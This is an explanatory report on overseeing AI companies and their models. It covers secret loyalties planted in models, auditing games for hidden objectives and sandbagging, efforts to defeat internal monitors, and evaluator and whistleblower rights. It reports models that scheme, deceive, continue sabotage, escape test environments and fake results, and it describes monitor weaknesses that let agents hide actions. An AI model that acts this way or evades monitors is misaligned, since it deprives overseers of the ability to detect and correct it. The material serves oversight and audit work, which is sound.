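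A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run. Amodei estimates that leading American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A waiting period would set a company back by less than its full length, because people and older models could continue the research, but several in a row could still use up much of a six-month lead. Amodei therefore wants to combine pacing with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

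President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, also quotes China's state-run Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline, but it would not let either government verify how fast the other's companies were improving their models.

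## Checking whether insiders are using AI to gain power

Measuring a company's progress shows how capable its newest model is, but not whose interests it serves. To look for misuse, an overseer can ask questions based on Forethought's three risk factors. For singular loyalty, she asks who can instruct the AI, who can change its rules, and whether it refuses unlawful orders from the company's leaders. For secret loyalty, she asks whether anyone trained the model to favour someone. For exclusive access, she asks who can use the best models, how much computing power they get, and who approves their access.

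*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending AI models against tampering, describes a dishonest insider as someone with legitimate access and good knowledge of the system. They might act out of ideology or a personal grievance, or because a foreign state recruited them. They can do only what their access and expertise allow. A chief executive has fewer limits, because he can give himself access and direct experts. He can also offer a business reason for almost anything, so an overseer needs records that other people keep.

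### Orders from the top

To check for singular loyalty, an overseer needs a list of everyone who can instruct the company's strongest models. It should include the people who write the models' standing instructions, those who can retrain the models, and those who approve changes to the rules for the models' behaviour. Forethought wants companies to publish these rules so that outsiders can object if the rules place one person's orders above the law.

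Anthropic publishes its rules for Claude as *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training and treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, highlights the constitution's instruction that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The instruction applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

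OpenAI's equivalent document is the *Model Spec* (2025). It contains a chain of command for resolving conflicting instructions and "red-line principles" based on human safety and human rights. Under these principles, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. But it does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, this would make the company a judge of morality for everyone.

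Anthropic's rule depends on Claude refusing improper orders, which an outsider can test by giving it one. OpenAI's red lines include promises about its own conduct, such as never using hidden instructions to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective. An outsider can check this promise only by seeing the instructions and finding out why someone wrote them.

Either company can change its rules. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic does not say who must approve an amendment, though he thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult. According to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*, the constitution is a tool for training Claude and does not create legal liability. An executive who wanted Claude to obey him could therefore try to remove the passage on power, or leave it in the published text and train an internal model on something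 else. An auditor would have to compare the published rules with those the company used in training and find out who approved each difference.

Good rules are also hard to write. Forethought suggests that AI systems should follow the law, refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system, and refuse to help executives escape their board's supervision. Requiring AI systems only to obey the law would not be enough, because inserting a secret loyalty may be legal. But strict rules can block ordinary research, which would give an executive a plausible reason to remove the rules.

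Someone also has to decide what an unclear rule means. If a model follows what the rule's writers meant, they gain power through intentions nobody else can see. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could use it to take over. If it relies on the text alone, it may act on a loophole. Forethought has no complete solution, but recommends testing both the rules and the models on a very large number of difficult cases, including absurd ones.

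An evaluator could test whether rank affects a model's refusals by sending it 100 unlawful requests as an ordinary employee and then the same 100 as the chief executive. If the model refused 95 of the employee's requests but only 60 of the chief executive's, it would be giving too much weight to rank. The evaluator would need to repeat the test on every version that insiders can use, because an insider could avoid refusals by using a version trained to comply. Anthropic, for example, tested a variant of Claude Mythos Preview that it had trained to comply with harmful requests.

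Anthropic reports departures from the constitution in its own system cards, the documents it publishes about each model. Outsiders have tested related behaviour. Andon Labs found that an early version of Mythos Preview was unusually aggressive when told to maximise profit in a simulated business. Another partner gave an early version AI research in which small acts of sabotage had already begun, and it was more than twice as likely as an older model to continue them. Neither experiment tested whether Claude would refuse an improper order from Anthropic's leaders.

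### Looking for a planted loyalty

A model can pass every test of its published rules and still favour someone in situations the tests did not cover. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, mention a frontier model in public use that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A model might pick up such a habit by accident, so an auditor would need the training records to find out whether anyone had intended it.

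Besides opening these records to auditors, Forethought wants several people to review all code used in development, and different teams to control different stages. An insider would then have to get help from more people or get a change past them. These measures slow the work and lose much of their value if the teams consist of AI systems that all answer to the same executive.

A company can also take a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends. A program calculates a short code from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the company stores this code in several safe places. If anyone changes the weights later, a newly calculated code will not match the stored one. This check would not detect disloyalty that arose during training, because the company would have fingerprinted a model that was already disloyal.

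### Experiments with hidden objectives

Researchers test auditing methods by deliberately giving a model a hidden flaw and asking others to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Anthropic says this was the only one of its major auditing exercises in which it worked extensively to make the flaw hard to find.

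The auditors' results depended on their access and methods. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools that analysed the inside of the model could recover its objective, whereas direct questions never did under realistic conditions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), black-box access, which lets auditors question a model but not look inside it, was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

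Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave the investigator one additional tool at a time. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

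The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

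Tools for looking inside the model helped less than one might expect from the 2025 game. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on some harder ones. The investigator sometimes failed to use a good tool, or saw relevant evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have. An auditor therefore needs time and skill as well as access, especially if a false lead could result in an accusation against an executive.

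One of the 14 behaviours was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers had used it while developing their tools, so the tools may find it more easily than a loyalty that was not used in development. In another behaviour, closer to favouring insiders, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this, but with one of the tools the investigator found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

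All 56 models had hidden behaviours, so the experiment did not measure how often the investigator would suspect a harmless model. Anthropic ran a smaller exercise with two harmless models and three that researchers had trained to undermine the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the three to conceal their behaviour.

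Lamerton and Roger tested loyalty to a person. They trained small open models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only in certain circumstances. The models did so about 70 per cent of the time in those circumstances, and otherwise behaved almost exactly as before. The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, collecting 30 answers from each model for each method.

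None of the methods exposed the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the circumstances that triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful method worked in 17 per cent of attempts, and several still found nothing.

This result suggests a practical way for auditors inside a company to check a model for a hidden beneficiary. They can list the people with the authority and opportunity to create such a loyalty, then compare the model's behaviour towards each person with its behaviour towards similar people. Lamerton and Roger made this comparison on models whose loyalties they already knew. One model showed loyal behaviour in 18 per cent of answers about the real beneficiary, and in 4 to 8 per cent when they substituted other politicians.

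Auditors also need an untampered model for comparison. In another test with full knowledge, the smallest model seemed loyal in 70 per cent of conversations before the researchers trained it to be loyal. Without that comparison, an auditor could have mistaken a weak model's general tendency to agree for loyalty to one man.

Screening the training data worked better than questioning. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate 100 random training conversations for anything worrying, and it picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data. Its ratings became less precise as the harmful share fell. If only a few harmful examples were planted, a random sample would probably miss them, so an auditor would have to screen the entire dataset.

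Anthropic's experience in 2026 also shows why auditors should not rely on questioning alone. In an exercise the company reported with Mythos Preview, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code under plausible conditions that did not arise in the company's current internal use. Anthropic's alignment audit missed the flaw, although audits had caught the flawed models in its earlier exercises. The company's system for monitoring internal use detected the harmful behaviour, and a separate tool flagged the data that had produced it.

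Later that year, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Nobody had planted that behaviour. An insider trying to evade an audit would also have the advantage of knowing how the company conducts it.

It is hard to tell from these experiments how well auditors would detect a real planted loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be unusually easy to audit, because they added each behaviour through narrow extra training that can leave readable traces. Lamerton and Roger's models were much smaller than frontier models, and the planted loyalty was crude enough for a person to recognise once it appeared. If a model gave its beneficiary slightly better advice over several months, its loyalty could be much harder to distinguish from an honest difference of opinion.

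Real auditors could also have evidence that the experiments left out, such as messages, approvals and testimony from staff who remember an odd request. But insiders can interfere with evidence. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with access to the training process could compromise the monitor as well as the model. An auditor should therefore be able to run her own monitor on a copy of the records that the company's leaders cannot alter.

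### Who uses the best models

A model without any hidden loyalty can still give its user enormous power if few other people have access to the model. An overseer can check for exclusive access by comparing a complete list of models with records of who used each one and how much computing power they used. Forethought proposes that companies log internal use and review it afterwards, taking each user's duties into account. For example, an employee who protects government networks might normally ask a hundred questions about their weaknesses, but the same questions from the finance director would need an explanation.

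Logs of AI use take time to review, may expose private or legally sensitive conversations, and can become a target for spies. Executives may ask for an exemption, arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk. If the company agrees, it won't have logs for the people whose misuse could do the most damage.

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview describes automated monitors that covered most internal users. They did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, which other systems logged. After the monitors filtered out likely false alarms, researchers reviewed about 50 records a week by hand. In a simple test, Anthropic hid five examples of bad behaviour in a day's records, and the system flagged four of them to a researcher.

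A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. An improved monitor resisted about three-quarters of their ordinary strategies, up from half, but the best strategy still succeeded almost every time. Anthropic said that it had fixed some of the weaknesses and that it already knew of worse ones.

This was a serious outside test, but it only checked whether the monitors would notice Claude misbehaving. If Claude faithfully helped an executive plan something improper, its behaviour might look like ordinary obedience, so a reviewer would have to ask whether the executive had a legitimate reason for the work.

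Forethought would also require more than one person to approve access to models without the usual safeguards, with additional approvals for projects that need a lot of computing power. Suppose three people must all agree, and each has a 70 per cent chance of rejecting an improper request. The request has a 2.7 per cent chance of getting through if they decide independently, but a 30 per cent chance if all three follow the same superior's view. The approvers should therefore not all depend on the executive for their jobs.

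Approval takes time, so a company cannot require three signatures for every experiment. Researchers routinely retrain models in ways that might weaken the models' safeguards, and requiring approval for every such change would stop much legitimate work. If only the largest projects needed approval, someone could avoid it by splitting a project into smaller ones. Reviewers could reduce this problem by adding up each person's use over a month.

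Sharing a capability makes it less useful for domination, because other people can use it to check or resist the person who wants power. Forethought would treat different capabilities differently:

- Companies would share AI for strategy and general intellectual work with the public where possible, or otherwise with their boards, employees, auditors and politicians from all parties.
- They would share AI for research with employees on several teams and with auditors, who could then look for loyalties that older tools would miss.
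- They would first give strong cyber capabilities to people who secure critical systems, and several parties would monitor the use.
- They would keep military capabilities within a small group, but several government bodies would oversee them.

Each additional user could leak or misuse a dangerous capability. Even with equal access to a model, a person with far more computing power can have a large advantage, because he can run more copies or let them work for longer. An overseer therefore has to compare both people's access to models and their computing power.

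### A constructed case

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of an AI company asks an engineer for a copy of the newest model with logging switched off, and for the use of 50,000 of the company's 500,000 chips for 30 days. The stated purpose is "strategic planning".

The size of the request alone indicates what the executive could do with it. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the project uses a third of that capacity, the total over 30 days is about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. He could instead use his tenth of the company's computing power to run the existing model. If the company's full computing power could run a million copies, his share could run 100,000. Working around the clock at human speed and skill, those copies would do the same amount of work as 420,000 people working 40 hours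 a week.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip schedule | Who reserved the chips, for how long and under what project name | Whether the name describes the real work |
| Power and chip use | That the chips were busy, even if the schedule showed them as idle | What they were doing |
| Logs of model use | Almost no recorded activity from 50,000 busy chips | The content of the missing conversations |
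| Permission history | Who switched off logging and who approved it | Whether the approvers understood the purpose |
| Model register and fingerprints | An extra copy, and whether anyone altered it | Why anyone altered it |
| Other teams' requests | Which projects lost chips and what explanation they received | Whether the explanation was honest |

If someone switches off the project's logs, the chip schedule and power readings would still show a large amount of activity with no matching logs. But the evaluator must get those records from someone the executive cannot order to change them. She should also compare the amount of unlogged activity with the normal level, since a faulty program could cause a few missing logs.

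In this invented company, two people outside the executive's chain of command must approve any unlogged use. Anyone who wants more than 5 per cent of the computing power must also notify the embedded evaluator and the directors who do not work for the company. The engineer should therefore tell the head of security, who contacts the approvers, directors and evaluator before anyone releases the chips. None of the laws described earlier requires the company to ask a government official first.

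The evaluator then looks for an innocent explanation. The executive may be preparing a merger and want to keep his legal advice confidential. This could explain why he wants privacy, but hardly why he needs 50,000 chips. The company could protect the advice by keeping the logs in a sealed archive that an independent director and an outside lawyer can open only together. If he accepts, he no longer has his main reason for switching off logging.

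The project might also be a safety test that uses a model without its usual restrictions. In that case, safety staff should know about it and have a plan that predates the evaluator's questions. If it is a secret training run, the research managers should be able to describe it, and the register should list its checkpoints. If it is a classified government contract, an official and a cleared employee other than the executive should be able to confirm that the work exists and needs this much computing power.

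Most unusual requests will probably be innocent. Suppose the company receives 1,000 a year and one is an abuse. If the first review flags 90 per cent of abuses and 5 per cent of innocent requests, about 98 per cent of the requests it flags will be innocent. The evaluator should therefore keep the inquiry confidential at this stage and make sure nobody deletes the records.

If every innocent explanation fails, she has evidence that one person obtained a powerful model and a lot of computing power without a valid reason, but she still would not know whether he planned to seize power. Proof of his purpose would probably have to come from the missing conversations, the altered model or someone who worked with him.

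### What current evaluators leave unexamined

An evaluator could have helped in this case only if her agreement let her see the chip schedule and permission history, and ask questions about the chief executive. The table compares the checks in this section with the published tasks of outside evaluators and the duties of the nearest authorities.

| Question | Closest current assignment | What nobody has a published assignment to examine |
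|---|---|---|
| Who can instruct the strongest models and change their rules? | Faculty can follow Anthropic's decisions about building and deploying models | The full list of these people and the changes they made |
| Do models refuse unlawful orders from company leaders? | Faculty assesses Anthropic's models; Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Whether a model treats its own company's leaders differently |
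| Has anyone planted a loyalty? | Apollo examines OpenAI's training data for incentives to undermine safeguards; Goodfire studies the inside of its models | Whether a model favours a particular executive, and who caused it |
| Who uses the best models, and with how much computing power? | METR studies misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; California receives summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Use by executives and their share of the computing power |
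| Who approves exceptions to logging and access rules? | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, but the limits of its authority are unclear | Exceptions that senior leaders request for themselves |

Companies' security staff may already make some of these checks without announcing it. This would help against a dishonest engineer, but the staff ultimately work for the people whose conduct an overseer would need to examine.

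Evaluators could do some of the missing work within their existing assignments. Apollo's team already sees selected training data and checkpoints at OpenAI, so it could also test whether those models favour the company's leaders. Faculty could ask Anthropic for a list of everyone who can change Claude's rules. Checking executives' use of computing power would be a larger step, because the records could reveal business plans, private conversations and unreleased research. A company might reasonably limit how many outsiders see these records, but at least one evaluator would need the right to examine them without the executives' permission.

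## Reporting a finding and getting it acted on

An embedded evaluator who discovers that a chief executive has obtained a powerful model without a valid reason cannot take it away from him. She has to convince someone who can, such as a manager, a director or a government official. Any of them can delay or do nothing, and the company can often remove evidence from her report before the public reads it.

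### From the evaluator's desk to a decision

The evaluator has to confirm the finding before she accuses anyone. A colleague should independently repeat the test or read the same records, and the evaluator should keep a dated copy of the evidence. The company can delay this work by providing records slowly or by deactivating the model, as OpenAI had done before outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The evaluator would also benefit from an agreement requiring the company to preserve any records she requests.

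She then tells the company, because it may have an innocent explanation or may need to stop a dangerous system at once. Managers can stall by disputing details or asking for more tests, so she should put the finding in writing and set a date for the reply. If the finding concerns an executive, she needs a contact who does not report to him, since an early warning would give him time to delete records. The company could end her contract or her access in response, and only the terms of her agreement are likely to prevent this.

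If the managers do nothing, she can go to the board. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to allow evaluators "prompt and unfiltered communication" with directors. Without this right, she depends on managers to pass the finding on, and they may soften it. Directors can also delay, especially if they owe their seats to the executive in question. She should therefore ask them to record when they received the finding and what they decided.

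A regulator may be able to act when the board does not. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as companies, and the European AI Office runs a confidential reporting service. A broad confidentiality agreement could discourage an evaluator from using either, which is one reason the letter asks companies to limit such agreements. Officials may also take months to investigate, and few have the power to block a model.

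Publication usually comes last because it can't be undone. The company can delay it for as long as the two sides argue about what to remove, unless the agreement sets a deadline.

Following these steps in order can take too long. Suppose confirmation and the company's reply take two weeks each, and the board and the redactions take four weeks each. The public would learn of the finding after 12 weeks. If capability doubles every four months, it would have grown by about 60 per cent by then. An evaluator who sees an immediate danger should therefore tell the company, the board and the regulator on the same day, and finish confirming the finding afterwards.

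### Apollo's publication terms at OpenAI

Apollo Research can publish its own conclusions about whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their safeguards, but OpenAI has some control over the evidence. Under the terms that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

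The ban on hiding bad news is useful but hard to enforce from outside. For example, evidence that OpenAI rewarded a model for deception would be embarrassing, but it would also reveal a detail of OpenAI's training methods, so OpenAI could honestly call it confidential. Readers would then see Apollo's conclusion and a note that some evidence was missing, and would have to decide how much to trust Apollo.

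Apollo can publish what employees say only with independent proof or a formal attestation, an official statement from OpenAI confirming the information. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the system's alerts and publish what it found. If Apollo has no access to those alerts, it has to ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

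This rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or one employee's misunderstanding as fact. But when Apollo asks OpenAI for a statement, OpenAI also learns that somebody has talked. Since OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, a manager might easily guess who it was. The rule would particularly hinder an inquiry into misuse of power, because the person the employee accuses may run the company that has to confirm the employee's account.

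### What other evaluators can publish

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, and in October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

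Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, although Anthropic may expand its rights after the review.

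METR's earlier work gave companies more control. Any company participating in its Frontier Risk Report could withdraw partway through for any reason. METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, but it let them remove any non-public information about themselves. It explicitly noted a removal only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

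| Work | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Any non-public information about the company | METR noted only highly relevant removals |
| METR and Redwood's study of monitoring at OpenAI | Sensitive information; the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | They could not disclose removals independently |
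| METR's study of faster AI research at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed material, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR's current access at Anthropic | Narrowly defined material | METR can publicly dispute a removal |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect the conclusions |
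| AI Evaluator Forum's proposal | Only material that threatens critical interests, within a time limit | The evaluator discloses the terms of the work |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of heavy redaction. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's removals, though some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it. The study appeared on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the narrower redaction terms, but Anthropic still had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR's next report should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

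### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's rights to publish are of little use if employees are afraid to talk to her. On 8 October 2026 three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, announced that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that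 the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group.

Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, and he calls the stated reason a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

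*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, describes the leak inquiry that preceded the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected that someone had leaked information to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the attack. It found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. Greenblatt denies giving reporters confidential information. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

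Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three say they received no written explanation. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who discusses secret model designs on an unapproved app. But the same investigation could lead other employees to avoid evaluators.

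Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now "afraid to talk to third parties" and afraid to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, though its agreement with Apollo strictly limits conversations with staff.

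Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. The rules could name an approved messaging service, list the few subjects that staff may not discuss, and let an employee talk to an evaluator without telling a manager. They would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff, since employees would have no reason to move these conversations to private phones.

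OpenAI had similar disputes before. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* says the company reportedly dismissed two safety-minded researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. It also cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information confidentially with an investigation into Altman's conduct. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up shares in OpenAI when he left so he could criticise the company.

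### Whistleblower protection

In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that people who wanted to speak up had no whistleblower protection, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Californian and European law now offers some protection, though mainly to employees who report to an authority.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
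|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | A suspected breach of the law | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, and people who work for contractors or suppliers | A breach of the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
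| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Trade secrets, in confidence, to an official or lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law | In force since 2016 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, and serious dangers to public safety, health or national security | Bill introduced in May 2025 |

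SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed her anyway.

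SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports does not include outside evaluators or journalists. An employee who tells METR about a danger therefore has weaker protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if METR is working on site. Legislators could add licensed evaluators to the list. The law also leaves out many employees whose jobs don't involve safety incidents. This may include an engineer who allocates chips, though she may be the only person to notice an executive's secret project. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken a law. Reserving a model for a few associates may not be illegal.

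Outside evaluators have little protection in the United States. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives them immunity under trade secret law if they confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to an official, but it does not stop the company from ending their access. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes calls for legal "safe harbors", which would shield them from lawsuits over good-faith work.

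European law offers broader protection. Someone who works for a company's contractor can qualify, and ending a supplier's contract early can count as retaliation. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have not taken appropriate action within three months (sometimes six) or the danger is imminent. Its practical value to a researcher in San Francisco is uncertain, since she would have to enforce European rights against an American employer.

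The federal bill would fill some of these gaps. It would cover dangers to national security as well as breaches of the law, so it might protect someone who reports a plan to misuse AI against the state. If this Congress does not pass it before the next one meets in January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether outside findings change decisions

Most of the known successes concern safeguards. In 2025 the US government's CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws. They first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user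 on websites. OpenAI says this and similar work with the UK's AISI produced stronger safeguards.

METR and Redwood researchers who studied OpenAI's internal monitoring in summer 2026 found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They gave the company a 61-page report, and CNA reports that OpenAI told the researchers it had repaired every weakness that affected safeguards in use. Google also changed Gemini's behaviour after FAR.AI's tests.

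There is much less evidence that outside findings have changed a release or a training run. In the best-known case, Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against deploying an early version because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version after correcting a fault that it thought explained most of this behaviour. Its own tests had pointed to the same fault, so Apollo's advice may not have been decisive.

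Other findings became public without delaying anything. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and found it capable of simple scheming. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) recounts that OpenAI released the model and Apollo published its results alongside the company's system card. Apollo thought the model too weak to cause a catastrophe in this way, so OpenAI was not ignoring a warning. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run in November 2026, the month METR reported the acceleration in its research, but Amodei linked the delay to safety and security work, not to METR's report.

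Larger decisions have mostly followed companies' own tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested were also internal decisions. Companies sometimes act on bad news, but these cases do not show that an outside evaluator could have obtained the same result.

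Companies probably accept some findings more easily because they give up little by acting on them. Repairing a flaw may take a few engineers a few days, while delaying a model can make a company lose its lead. The public record may also be misleading, because companies like to announce repairs, and an evaluator whose advice they ignored may have signed an agreement not to mention it.

A published finding can have more influence than one that only the company reads. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack included many details that OpenAI could have kept to itself. It alarmed Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, who resigned within days and warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. Amodei and Altman soon endorsed slower development and embedded evaluators. The report was not the only cause, since more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown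 in July.

### Secrecy and confidential reports to a regulator

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some secrecy is justified because certain safety information would help malicious actors, and details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the confidential information and publish their evidence and conclusions. This approach is reasonable for security flaws, which attackers could exploit before the company fixes them. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, and AI evaluators could do the same.

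Customers' data is usually easy to leave out of a report, because the public rarely needs to know whose conversation exposed a problem. Trade secrets are harder to leave out, because a fact that is valuable to a competitor can also be essential to understanding a risk. Anthropic does not let METR see its model architectures, the basic designs of its models, yet the researchers dismissed by OpenAI had warned that new architectures could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator who cannot see the design may have to infer the danger from the model's behaviour.

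A finding about who commands the AI could run into the same problem, since a company might call an executive's use of computing power commercially sensitive. The evaluator could report that one person had used over a tenth of the company's computing power without the required approval, but leave out the number of chips and the project's technical details so that competitors would learn almost nothing useful.

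A confidential report to a regulator is a middle course between publishing everything and telling only the company. The evaluator would send the full evidence to officials and the company at the same time, and publish a shorter version that mentions the confidential report. Officials could then check whether the company's redactions were justified and whether it had fixed the problem. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI lacked the second check, since they had not verified the company's fixes when they published their summary.

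The regulator can also bury the finding. Its staff may be too busy to read the report or unwilling to confront a company the government depends on, and its files could leak. A law could require officials to reply within 30 days and publish how many reports they receive and act on. It could also let the evaluator take an unanswered report to a legislative committee. She would need to be able to go to the committee from the start if her evidence suggested that the company was helping the head of government, since he might control the regulator.

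## Supervising AI used by governments and armed forces

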